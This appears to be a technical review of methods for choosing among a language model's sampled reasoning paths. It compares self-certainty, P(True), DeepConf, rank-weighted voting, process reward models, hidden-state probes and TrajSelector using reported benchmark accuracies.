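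High self-certainty does not show that the chosen token is correct. Suppose the four tokens are plus, minus, times and divide, and the problem calls for subtraction. In both columns of the table, the generator has written a plus sign, so the path is wrong. The higher self-certainty in the right-hand column shows only that the generator has nearly ruled out times and divide. A distribution can be concentrated because sound algebra leaves one possible next symbol, but it can also be concentrated because the generator is completing a stock phrase or following a misreading of the problem with high confidence.

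Kang and colleagues give a partial theoretical reason to expect self-certainty to be linked to correctness. A small training step that makes a token more probable also raises self-certainty at that position if the token's probability already exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. In the left column that sum is 0.52, so further training on the first token would raise self-certainty. Training therefore tends to make a model more self-certain where it has learned what to write. But the theorem holds whether the training text is true or false, so experiments are needed to show how well self-certainty separates right paths from wrong ones.

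### Self-certainty as a selector

In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 paths per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6. They first compared the formulas on LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after the model, so the model is unlikely to have trained on its questions. With eight paths, choosing by perplexity gave 20.44% accuracy and self-certainty gave 20.87%. With 32 paths, accuracy fell to 18.32% for perplexity and rose to 22.01% for self-certainty. Self-certainty was the only formula whose accuracy was still improving at 32 and 64 paths.

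Kang and colleagues attribute this partly to response length. On the same benchmark, every other measure they tried gave higher confidence to longer responses, while self-certainty was nearly unrelated to length. Length is a poor guide to quality, and a larger sample contains more long responses to choose from.

Perplexity also favours responses that never reach an answer. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, each next token is easy to predict, so perplexity is low. On the fourth of MATH's five difficulty levels, these responses had high confidence when measured by perplexity but low confidence when measured by self-certainty. But this can't explain the drop on LiveBench-Math, because Kang and colleagues excluded responses without a readable answer from that comparison.

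They then compared self-certainty with majority voting. The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference also includes two reward models, which the earlier preprint lacked. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the PRMs that the Qwen team released, and the ORM has 3 billion parameters. CRUXEval-O asks for the output of short Python programs. LiveBench-Math figures are for 32 paths and the others for 64:

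| Way of choosing | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 17.66% | 82.08% | 49.09% | 42.93% |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.32% | 87.81% | 51.96% | 45.10% |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01% | 88.90% | 56.70% | 45.83% |
| Majority voting | 26.25% | 90.99% | 63.40% | 50.42% |
| ORM | not tested | 89.91% | not tested | 39.62% |
| PRM | not tested | 95.15% | not tested | 48.61% |

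Self-certainty is informative about correctness, since on MATH it beats taking the first readable answer by 7.6 points. But it scores lower than majority voting on all four benchmarks, by 6.7 points on MATH. Voting also did better with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scoring 87.62% against 84.08% for self-certainty in a single trial with 64 paths on level 3 of MATH.

Kang and colleagues ran the PRM on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O, and it beat self-certainty on both. It also beat voting on GSM8K, but not on CRUXEval-O, which is far from the mathematics the PRM was trained on. They did not run it on MATH, where self-certainty trailed voting most, so their paper doesn't show how a PRM compares with self-certainty there.

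Self-certainty is more useful when there are no answers to count, such as when the paths are computer programs. On LiveCodeBench's code-writing tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.12% with greedy decoding, and choosing the program with the highest self-certainty out of 64 raised this to 21.90%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the score rose from 52.12% to 55.43%.

Kang and colleagues also tried measuring the distance from typical token frequencies in MATH solutions instead of from a uniform distribution. This hardly changed the results on MATH, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 88.55% to 86.35%, which suggests that the reference distribution was too specific to MATH.

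### Weighting votes by rank

When paths end in comparable answers, a developer can use confidence to adjust the vote, but the obvious ways of doing this work poorly. Kang and colleagues averaged the self-certainty of the paths behind each answer and chose the answer with the highest average. Accuracy on MATH was 46.92% with eight paths and only 32.94% with 64. A larger sample contains more wrong answers that appear only once, and any of them can win with a single high score. Adding the scores instead of averaging them gave 63.51% with 64 paths, almost the same as a plain count, because self-certainty scores for one problem tend to lie close together, so every path gets nearly the same weight.

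Their solution uses only the order of the scores. It ranks the $N$ paths from most to least confident and gives the path at rank $r$ a vote of

$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p.$$

The method adapts the Borda count, a way of combining ranked ballots in elections. With $p=0$, every path gets one vote, which is majority voting. As $p$ grows, the path with the highest confidence outweighs all the others, and the method becomes best-of-N.

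Suppose there are five paths. The two most confident reach answer X and the other three reach answer Y:

| Rank | Answer | Vote at p = 0.3 | Vote at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1.62 | 5 |
| 2 | X | 1.52 | 4 |
| 3 | Y | 1.39 | 3 |
| 4 | Y | 1.23 | 2 |
| 5 | Y | 1.00 | 1 |
| **Total for X** | | **3.14** | **9** |
| **Total for Y** | | **3.62** | **6** |

At $p=0.3$ the majority wins, and at $p=1$ the confident minority does. The result changes at about $p=0.47$.

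Rank-weighted voting can find the right answer when majority voting and best-of-N both fail. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, so the correct total is $64. The most confident of six paths treats the discount as compounding and gets $12.50, the next two get $64, and the last three get $50. Best-of-N returns $12.50 and majority voting returns $50. Rank-weighted voting with $p=1$ gives 6 votes to $12.50, 9 to $64 and 6 to $50, so it returns $64.

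On MATH with 64 paths, rank-weighted voting reached 64.10% at $p=1.2$, compared with 63.40% for majority voting. Kang and colleagues tried several values of $p$ on the same test problems and this was the best, so 64.10% is a slightly optimistic estimate. Accuracy was 63.60% at $p=0.3$ and fell to 60.02% at $p=2$. The best value of $p$ rose with the number of paths. They suggest 0.3 for up to 16 paths and 1.2 for 32 or more, or preferably tuning $p$ on a few hundred problems from the target task.

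Newer models show the same gap between using the score to choose one path and using it to weight votes. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports 2026 tests in which best-of-N with self-certainty reached 73.85% and rank-weighted voting reached 79.63%. Both methods used the same 256 paths per problem and the same self-certainty scores, so the difference of nearly six points comes entirely from how they used the scores.

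### Asking the generator whether it is right

A developer can also add a short prompt after a finished path, asking the generator to rate its confidence as 0 or 1. The digit that the generator writes is its stated confidence, while P(True) uses the probability of the token "1":

$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{"1"}\mid \text{problem, path, rating prompt}).$$

P(True) is a confidence score because it comes from the generator's probabilities. Some developers instead ask the generator to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Stated confidence needs only text, so it also works with services that hide the probabilities.

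Both methods need one extra call per path. According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, the generator reads about 20 more tokens and writes one, compared with hundreds of tokens in a typical path. This is true only if the serving software has kept its calculations for the path. Otherwise, the generator must read the whole path again, although reading still takes much less compute than writing.

Taubenfeld and colleagues used these ratings as voting weights. If path $i$ has confidence $c_i$, its vote is

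$$w_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_k\exp(c_k/T)}.$$

The setting $T$ controls how much confidence matters. When $T$ is very large, all paths count equally, and when it is very small, only the most confident path counts. Suppose one path reaches answer A with a P(True) of 0.9 and two reach answer B with 0.8 each. At $T=0.1$, the path for A counts 2.7 times as much as each path for B, so A wins. At $T=0.2$, it counts only 1.6 times as much, so B wins.

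They tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, and tuned $T$ for each model and measure on a tenth of the questions. The table shows the share of samples that weighted voting saved, compared with a plain vote of the same accuracy:

| Confidence measure | Savings with 5 paths | Savings with 10 paths |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 41% | 46% |
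| Response probability | 22% | 31% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 22% | 30% |
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 18% | 10% |

With P(True), ten weighted paths did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. At ten paths, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% relative to the plain vote, but plain voting improves so slowly by then that it needs many more paths to match even this small gain.

The weighting formula accounts for part of the benefit. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) directly as the weight, the savings with ten paths fell from 46% to 32%. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues gained nothing by weighting votes with response probability, since a low $T$ would have magnified the small differences between their weights. But a badly chosen $T$ can lower accuracy. With ratings from 0 to 100 and $T=1$, one path rated 95 outweighs 148 paths rated 90, and accuracy with 30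 paths fell 2.6% below that of a plain vote.

Choosing the path with the highest P(True) was also worse than voting. With ten paths, it was 4.5% less accurate in relative terms, which is about as accurate as a plain vote over five paths. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model trained to state its confidence. With 16 attempts at each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, the most confident answer was right 77.75% of the time, compared with 78.59% for majority voting and 79.05% for weighted voting. At least one attempt was right for 87.19% of the questions, so all three methods missed most of the possible gain.

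Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked whether low-confidence responses were more likely to contain visibly poor reasoning. Two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the scores or the correct answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Skipped calculations appeared in 22% of the low-confidence responses and 2% of the high-confidence ones. Wavering between several answers was slightly more common in the high-confidence responses.

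Higher confidence does not go with better reasoning in every model. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a path's confidence by its least probable tokens and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning on a 100-point scale. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average grade rose from 72.2 in the most confident half of the paths to 79.9 in the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the answers in the top tenth were right. A developer who wants readable reasoning as well as a right answer can't assume that the most confident path provides it.

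### DeepConf: scoring the weakest or final stretch

Averaging over a long path can hide a short breakdown. Suppose a path has 20,000 tokens, with a confidence of 18 at most of them and 12 during a confused stretch of 1,000. Its average is 17.7, higher than that of a path with a steady 17.5. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, presented DeepConf, a method that scores parts of a path instead. At each position it computes

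$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

over the $k$ most probable tokens, with $k=20$ in practice. It then uses one of these path scores:

- **Lowest group confidence** is the lowest average of $C_i$ in any window of consecutive tokens, usually 2,048 of them.
- **Bottom-10% confidence** is the mean of the lowest tenth of those window averages.
- **Tail confidence** is the average over the end of the path, usually the last 2,048 tokens.

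Fu and colleagues look at windows because confidence often drops sharply where a model repeatedly writes "wait" or "think again", and they found that errors tend to follow. They chose the tail because long reasoning often gets worse towards the end.

Fu and colleagues call the average of $C_i$ over the whole path self-certainty, and *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does the same. Kang and colleagues' self-certainty is a different score because it covers the whole vocabulary. In the four-token example, using only the top two tokens gives 1.33 for the left column and 0.80 for the right, which reverses the order because the nearly impossible tokens no longer count and a strong runner-up now lowers the score. Results for one version may therefore not hold for the other.

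DeepConf normally keeps either the top 10% or top 90% of paths by confidence and takes a weighted vote among them. Fu and colleagues tested this with five open reasoning models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated 4,096 paths per problem, drew 512 at random for each vote and repeated the draw 64 times. The best-known result is for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A single path was right 91.8% of the time, majority voting scored 97.0%, and tail confidence with the top-10% filter scored 99.9%.

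The averages over 23 combinations of model and benchmark are more modest. Majority voting scored 83.0%:

| Part of the path scored | Weighted vote, all paths | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest window of 2,048 tokens | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0% | 81.9% |

Weighting alone changes almost nothing, again because the scores are so similar. Nearly all the gain comes from discarding paths. Scoring only the weakest or final stretch of a path adds about half a point over scoring the whole path. Scoring the opening doesn't help, since it is mostly planning and restatement of the problem.

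Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With tail confidence and the top-10% filter, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on the HMMT 2025 competition. Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. When Fu and colleagues filtered by lowest group confidence, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 combinations of model and competition and fell in the other eight. They attribute the losses to cases where the most confident paths agree on a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% of paths changed accuracy by less than a point either way.

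These competitions are also very small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the noise from sampling paths, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

Later comparisons found similar results. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 paths per question and found that DeepConf's scores barely changed majority-vote results unless the 10% filter left only about 13 paths. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights votes by how confidence changes along a path. Its method beat majority voting by 5.4%, the whole-path version of DeepConf by 4.8% and the filtered tail version by 1.7%, so whole-path confidence was again little better than majority voting. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for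 WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to tasks on websites. The best version scored 43.8% on one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

### Stopping weak paths early

DeepConf can also save computation by abandoning a path before it is finished:

1. Generate 16 complete paths and find the lowest group confidence of each.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of these paths would pass (the strict version) or the top 90% (the cautious version).
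3. Generate more paths one at a time, and stop any path when the average confidence in its current window falls below the threshold.
4. After each path, hold a weighted vote. Finish when one answer has at least 95% of the weight or the number of paths reaches the limit.

A path's lowest window average never rises as the path grows. Once it falls below the threshold, the filter would reject the finished path anyway, so stopping early loses no votes. Tail confidence can't justify stopping early because it depends on how the path ends.

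With a limit of 512 paths, the strict version cut GPT-OSS-120B's output on AIME 2025 by 84.7%, from 323 million tokens to 49 million. Accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for majority voting. The paper's summary puts this reduction next to the 99.9% accuracy, but that accuracy came from a different procedure, which used tail confidence on finished paths and did not reduce the number of tokens.

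Across the models and benchmarks, the strict version saved between 43% and 85% of the tokens, usually with similar or better accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy was 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The cautious version saved between 16% and 59% of the tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Much of the saving comes from ending the vote early, which doesn't require a confidence score. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a full vote of 512 paths used 200 million tokens. Stopping weak paths reduced this to 140 million, and ending the vote at 95% agreement reduced it further to 66 million. Ordinary majority voting could also stop once most paths agree, but Fu and colleagues compared DeepConf with a vote that always used all 512 paths. Their figures therefore overstate how much of the saving is due to confidence.

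## Best-of-N: what comparisons on finished paths show

Best-of-N is the simplest setting for comparing PRMs with confidence scores, because every scorer chooses from the same finished paths. Kang and colleagues made this comparison on only two benchmarks. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider test of eight PRMs, nine confidence scores and a small internal-state probe on mathematics, planning and general question answering. The PRMs and the probe were far better than the confidence scores at finding wrong steps, but their advantage at choosing a whole path was much smaller and sometimes absent.

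### A probe that reads the generator's internal signals

A PRM reads the text of a path. As the generator writes that text, it also computes numbers that never appear in it. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Attention weights set how much each token's representation draws on earlier tokens, and logits are the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Ni and colleagues trained one version of their probe on the hidden states from all layers, and another on the attention weights over the five preceding tokens together with the logits of the most likely next tokens.

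Both versions score a step in the same way:

1. Convert each token's signals into a list of 512 numbers.
2. Pass these lists through a single transformer layer (the building block of a language model), so that each token's list takes account of the others in the step.
3. Average the lists over all the tokens in the step.
4. Feed the average into a two-layer network that outputs the probability that the step is correct.

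The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter PRMs in the comparison are about 750 to 810 times larger. Training changes only the probe, not the generator, but each generator needs its own probe because hidden states differ between models.

For training data, Ni and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to generate three paths for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, about 32,000 paths in all. DeepSeek-R1 then labelled every step for some probes, and Qwen3-8B labelled its own steps for others. Ni and colleagues call the self-labelled probes self-supervised, although Qwen3-8B was given the correct answer to each problem when it labelled the steps. They put the cost of the labels at about $200 in the main text, but at more than $2,000 in their discussion of limitations.

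### Finding wrong steps

Ni and colleagues first tested whether each scorer could distinguish wrong steps from right ones. Qwen3-8B generated one path per question, and DeepSeek-R1 labeled which steps were wrong. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of steps from PRM800K and on 87% to 99% of steps in six other datasets.

The measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. If a scorer flags the steps with the worst scores, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong steps that are flagged. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scores get a PR-AUC about equal to the share of steps that are wrong. That share was 6% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 59% for meeting planning, so a PR-AUC of 0.6 is excellent on GSM8K but little better than chance on meeting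 planning.

| Scorer | Mathematics (3 datasets) | Planning and question answering (5) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Self-certainty | 0.156 | 0.401 | 0.309 |
| Sequence probability | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe on attention and logits, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |
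| Probe on attention and logits, own labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Probe on hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Probe on hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

Sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the step's tokens, was the best of the nine confidence scores, but it was only 0.048 above random. Three of the other scores did no better, even though they compare each step with ten alternatives that the generator has to write. P(True), which worked best for weighting votes in the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, fell slightly below random on both MATH and GSM8K.

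The two strongest PRMs slightly outperformed the probes in mathematics, but the probes did better elsewhere. Most of the PRMs were trained only on mathematics, as were the probes. However, Ni and colleagues chose which training checkpoint of the probes to keep partly by testing on samples from ScienceQA and StrategyQA, so the question-answering datasets were not an entirely independent test of the probes.

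The probes lead overall, but not for every generator. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a probe on attention and logits scored 0.448 and the best PRM scored 0.474. For Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before answering, a hidden-state probe scored 0.585 and the best PRM scored 0.613. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the probe led by 0.447 to 0.427.

This test is also limited by having only one path per question, so any scorer in it could do well by giving low scores to most steps in hard questions, even with no skill at ranking within a question.

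### Choosing a whole path

For the best-of-N test, Qwen3-8B wrote ten paths per question in mathematics and question answering and five in planning, at a temperature of 1.0. Ni and colleagues left the confidence scores out of this test because they had done so badly at finding wrong steps. The last column gives the average without trip planning, for reasons explained below:

| Way of choosing | Mathematics | Planning and question answering | All eight | Without trip planning |
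|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single path | 87.4% | 43.3% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Universal-PRM (7 billion parameters) | 89.7% | 44.5% | 61.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 89.2% | 44.8% | 61.5% | 69.2% |
| Probe on hidden states, own labels | 89.7% | 45.8% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Probe on attention and logits, own labels | 88.5% | 46.5% | 62.3% | 69.8% |
| Probe on attention and logits, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 89.0% | 47.1% | 62.8% | 69.4% |

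A perfect selector would have reached 75.8%. (Ni and colleagues report 72.1%, but their figures for the eight datasets average 75.8%.) The best PRMs gained 1.7 of a possible 16 points over a single path, and the best probe gained 3.0. The hidden-state probe with its own labels was clearly the best at finding wrong steps but not at choosing paths.

Much of the best probe's lead comes from trip planning, where the generator has to arrange stays in several cities around fixed dates and available flights. The probe chose a correct plan for 17.2% of trips, compared with 7.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Without trip planning, its lead over that PRM shrinks from 1.3 points to about 0.2.

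Trip planning also shows that a PRM that is better at finding errors can be worse at choosing paths. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a PR-AUC of 0.711 on the steps of trip plans, well above the 0.524 of random scores, but its choices were right less often than a single path, which was right 8.1% of the time. A PRM with 1.5 billion parameters had a PR-AUC of only 0.597 but chose a right plan 15.6% of the time. One likely reason is that more than half of all steps in these plans were wrong. When nearly every plan contains several wrong steps, identifying them may not help much in choosing a plan that meets all the requirements.

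A larger generator helped far more here than any selector. Qwen3-14B got 38.7% of the trips right with a single path, while even a perfect choice among five paths from Qwen3-8B would have reached only 36.2%.

Ni and colleagues report majority-voting results for three of the datasets. On GSM8K, voting scored 97.6%, and no PRM or probe beat it by more than 0.2 points. On ScienceQA, a school science dataset, voting scored 92.5%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 96.9% and the probes scored between 95.8% and 97.1%. A good scorer can therefore improve on a vote when the generator repeats the same mistake.

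### Why confidence can match a PRM on average

Ni and colleagues did include confidence scores in a best-of-10 test with Qwen3-1.7B, which reasoned at length before answering. Here the weak error detectors did surprisingly well:

| Way of choosing | Mathematics (3 datasets) | StrategyQA | ScienceQA | All five | Without ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single path | 57.5% | 43.2% | 48.3% | 52.8% | 53.9% |
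| Sequence probability | 64.2% | 50.9% | 59.7% | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Entropy | 64.3% | 49.4% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.0% | 44.8% | 51.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 69.4% | 54.6% | 47.2% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Universal-PRM | 69.8% | 48.5% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Probe on hidden states | 68.4% | 51.8% | 45.9% | 60.6% | 64.2% |

Averaged over all five datasets, sequence probability beat four of the six PRMs and tied with the probe. But without ScienceQA, it fell behind five of the six PRMs and trailed the probe by 3.4 points. Every PRM beat it in mathematics.

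The tie reflects the PRMs' failures as much as the strength of confidence. On ScienceQA, three of the PRMs and the probe chose right answers less often than a single path would have. Confidence scores gained more than 11 points there, perhaps because uncertainty about a short factual answer shows up in the token probabilities more directly than a mistake in a long calculation does. Best-of-N only requires the right path to score higher overall, so confidence scores can work without locating any error.

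The results for sequence probability and perplexity are identical on every dataset, although only perplexity corrects for length. The two scores should usually lead to different choices of path, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The entropy results are separate and support the same conclusion.

### Combining a probe with a PRM

A PRM can use knowledge that the generator lacks, while a probe can pick up signs of uncertainty that never reach the text. To see whether the two complement each other, Ni and colleagues fed both scores into a logistic regression, a simple formula that learns how much weight to give each one. They fitted it on 200 training questions and measured how well it found wrong steps in paths from Qwen3-8B:

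| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on attention and logits alone | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K alone | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |
| The two together | 0.613 | 0.674 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B alone | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 |
| The probe with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.327 |

The combination had a higher PR-AUC than either of its parts every time. But the trip-planning results show that finding wrong steps better does not guarantee better choices between paths.

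Ni and colleagues also tried running the PRM only on steps that the probe scored as doubtful. On MATH, this skipped about 56% of the PRM's work and matched the full PRM's PR-AUC of 0.585. With the same threshold on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs, PR-AUC fell from 0.301 to 0.234. A more cautious threshold avoided the loss but skipped only 31% of the work, so a developer would have to tune the threshold for each kind of problem.

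In a further test, the scores guided a beam search that kept five partial paths and tried five continuations of each. The four probes averaged between 70.0% and 76.6% over seven datasets, and the two PRMs tested scored 70.7% and 71.6%. All six scorers did worse on MATH than the 92.4% that Ni and colleagues report for a single ordinary path. The best probes' lead over the PRMs therefore does not show that beam search was worth running on these problems.

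### Hard questions and wrong paths

The averages that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2026, in which self-certainty ranked questions by difficulty better than it ranked paths to one question, hide wide differences between generators. They collected 512 paths for every combination of five generators and 258 questions, which came from two years of the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

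| Generator | Paths to the same question | All questions | Questions with both right and wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.491 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.619 |

In every column, 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 4 26B, self-certainty ranks questions no better than chance once the questions that the model always or never got right are left out, although few questions remain and the estimate is very uncertain. The two Gemma models are from 2026, but Zhou and colleagues tested no PRMs, so their results can't show whether a PRM would rank these paths better.

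The choice of formula also matters. For paths to the same question, entropy averaged 0.532 and the log-probability of the most likely token 0.528, both close to chance, compared with 0.615 for self-certainty (calculated from the 20 most probable tokens, as in DeepConf). An even simpler measure did as well as self-certainty. If $p_{(1)}$ is the probability of the most likely token and $p_{(20)}$ that of the twentieth, the logit gap is

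$$\Delta=\log p_{(1)}-\log p_{(20)}.$$

Any confidence score partly reflects things unrelated to correctness, such as token type. Self-certainty averaged 11.7 on tokens that form words, 16.4 on mathematical symbols and 19.5 on digits. A path with more arithmetic can therefore score higher than one with more explanation in words, even if both are right. When Zhou and colleagues gave words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight, the logit gap ranked paths slightly better for four of the five generators, by at most 0.023.

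The position of the tokens was more useful. The first part of a path showed almost nothing about whether that path was right, but it did help identify hard questions. Most of the information about the path's correctness was near the end, and the tokens of the final answer alone gave an average of 0.633. Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern within steps, where the last token had the most influence on the probe's score in about 40% of cases.

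Zhou and colleagues built a selection method on this difference:

1. Calculate the average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each new path.
2. Keep sampling until 32 paths exceed a threshold set for the generator, or until there are 256 paths. Easy questions reach the target sooner.
3. Rank all the paths by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
4. Hold a vote in which higher-ranked paths count for more.

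The method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over 256 paths per question, and used 17.6% of the tokens those 256 paths would have needed. Nearly all of the saving comes from the first two steps, since a plain vote over the smaller samples still reached 78.44%.

The benefit of weighting the votes depended on how well confidence ranked paths to the same question. With 256 paths, weighting by confidence over the last 500 tokens added 1.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and 2.3 for Gemma 4 E4B. It added 0.1 for Gemma 4 26B and nothing for GPT-OSS-20B, the two generators with the weakest within-question ranking. A confidence score that helps with one generator may therefore not help with another.

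### PRM gains shrink as the generator improves

PRMs depend on the generator too. Jia and colleagues trained six PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and used them to choose among 64 paths from three generators on MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. The table shows each PRM's accuracy relative to majority voting, in percentage points:

| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
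|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable credit assignment | +12.6 | +4.6 | +0.8 |
| SCAN (continuation labels with noise reduction) | +10.8 | +3.2 | −1.4 |
| *Math-Shepherd* (continuation labels) | +10.4 | +2.2 | −1.0 |
| PQM (ranking of steps) | +6.0 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Implicit PRM | −5.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| OmegaPRM | −5.6 | −5.8 | −2.2 |
| *Accuracy of majority voting* | *22.8%* | *63.2%* | *70.6%* |

The four PRMs that beat voting with Mistral-7B, the weakest generator, gained far less over it with Qwen2.5-7B. Only learnable credit assignment still beat voting, by four problems out of 500. The two methods that did badly with Mistral-7B did not show this decline, so a stronger generator does not make every PRM perform worse relative to voting.

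The decline is partly because a stronger generator leaves fewer mistakes to correct. But learnable credit assignment also removed a smaller share of majority voting's errors as the generator improved: 16% with Mistral-7B, 13% with Llama-3.1-8B and 3% with Qwen2.5-7B. The relationship between verifier and generator may explain the rest of the decline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is much better at mathematics than Mistral-7B, so a PRM built on it can recognise mistakes that Mistral-7B cannot. Qwen2.5-7B is much closer to it in ability and comes from the same family, so the two models may also miss some of the same mistakes. Three generators from three families are too few to test this explanation.

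Sampling more paths doesn't restore the PRM's advantage. With eight paths from Qwen2.5-7B, the implicit PRM beat majority voting by 2.6 points, but with 64 paths it trailed by 1.4. Voting became more accurate as the sample grew, while the PRM had more wrong paths that it could score too highly.

On easy benchmarks, a strong generator can make a scorer unnecessary. In Ni and colleagues' tests, majority voting over ten paths from Phi-4 answered every GSM8K question correctly. Some PRMs matched this, while others sometimes chose a wrong path.

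### TrajSelector: a verifier trained on one generator's paths

The same problem appears in harder tests with a newer generator. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared seven existing reward models with majority voting on competition mathematics, using long reasoning paths from Qwen3-8B. They also built their own verifier for this generator.

The verifier is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that takes hidden states as input instead of text. The method splits a path into steps at double line breaks, takes the generator's last-layer hidden state at the final token of each step, and passes the whole sequence of states to the verifier. For each step, the verifier gives the probabilities of three classes, which are right, wrong and a buffer for unclear cases. The step's score is the probability of "right", and the path's score is the mean over all steps.

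Yu and colleagues trained the verifier on 133,000 paths, half of them with right answers, and used no step labels. Every step simply received the label of its path's final answer. This mislabels the sound steps in failed paths, and the buffer class exists to limit the damage. For a step in a path with a wrong answer, the loss is

$$-\log\,(p_{\text{wrong}}+p_{\text{buffer}}).$$

Suppose the step is sound but labelled "wrong", and the verifier gives 0.3 to "right", 0.1 to "wrong" and 0.6 to the buffer. The loss is then 0.36. Without the buffer, the same ratio of "right" to "wrong" would be 0.75 to 0.25, and the loss of 1.39 would push the verifier much harder towards the false label. A weakness of the formula is that a verifier could put every step in the buffer, have no loss and learn nothing, but the results suggest that this did not happen.

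The table counts the problems solved, out of 260 from six competition-style benchmarks:

| Way of choosing | 16 paths | 32 paths |
|---|---|---|
| A random path | 104 | 104 |
| Five other reward models | 107 to 115 | 105 to 115 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 113 | 119 |
| EurusPRM | 122 | 127 |
| Majority voting | 122 | 124 |
| TrajSelector | 130 | 137 |
| At least one right path | 161 | 168 |

With 32 paths per problem, six of the seven existing reward models solved fewer problems than majority voting. TrajSelector solved 13 more than voting, six of them on BeyondAIME, the largest of the benchmarks. That is a substantial gain for such a small verifier, but it missed 31 problems where at least one path was right.

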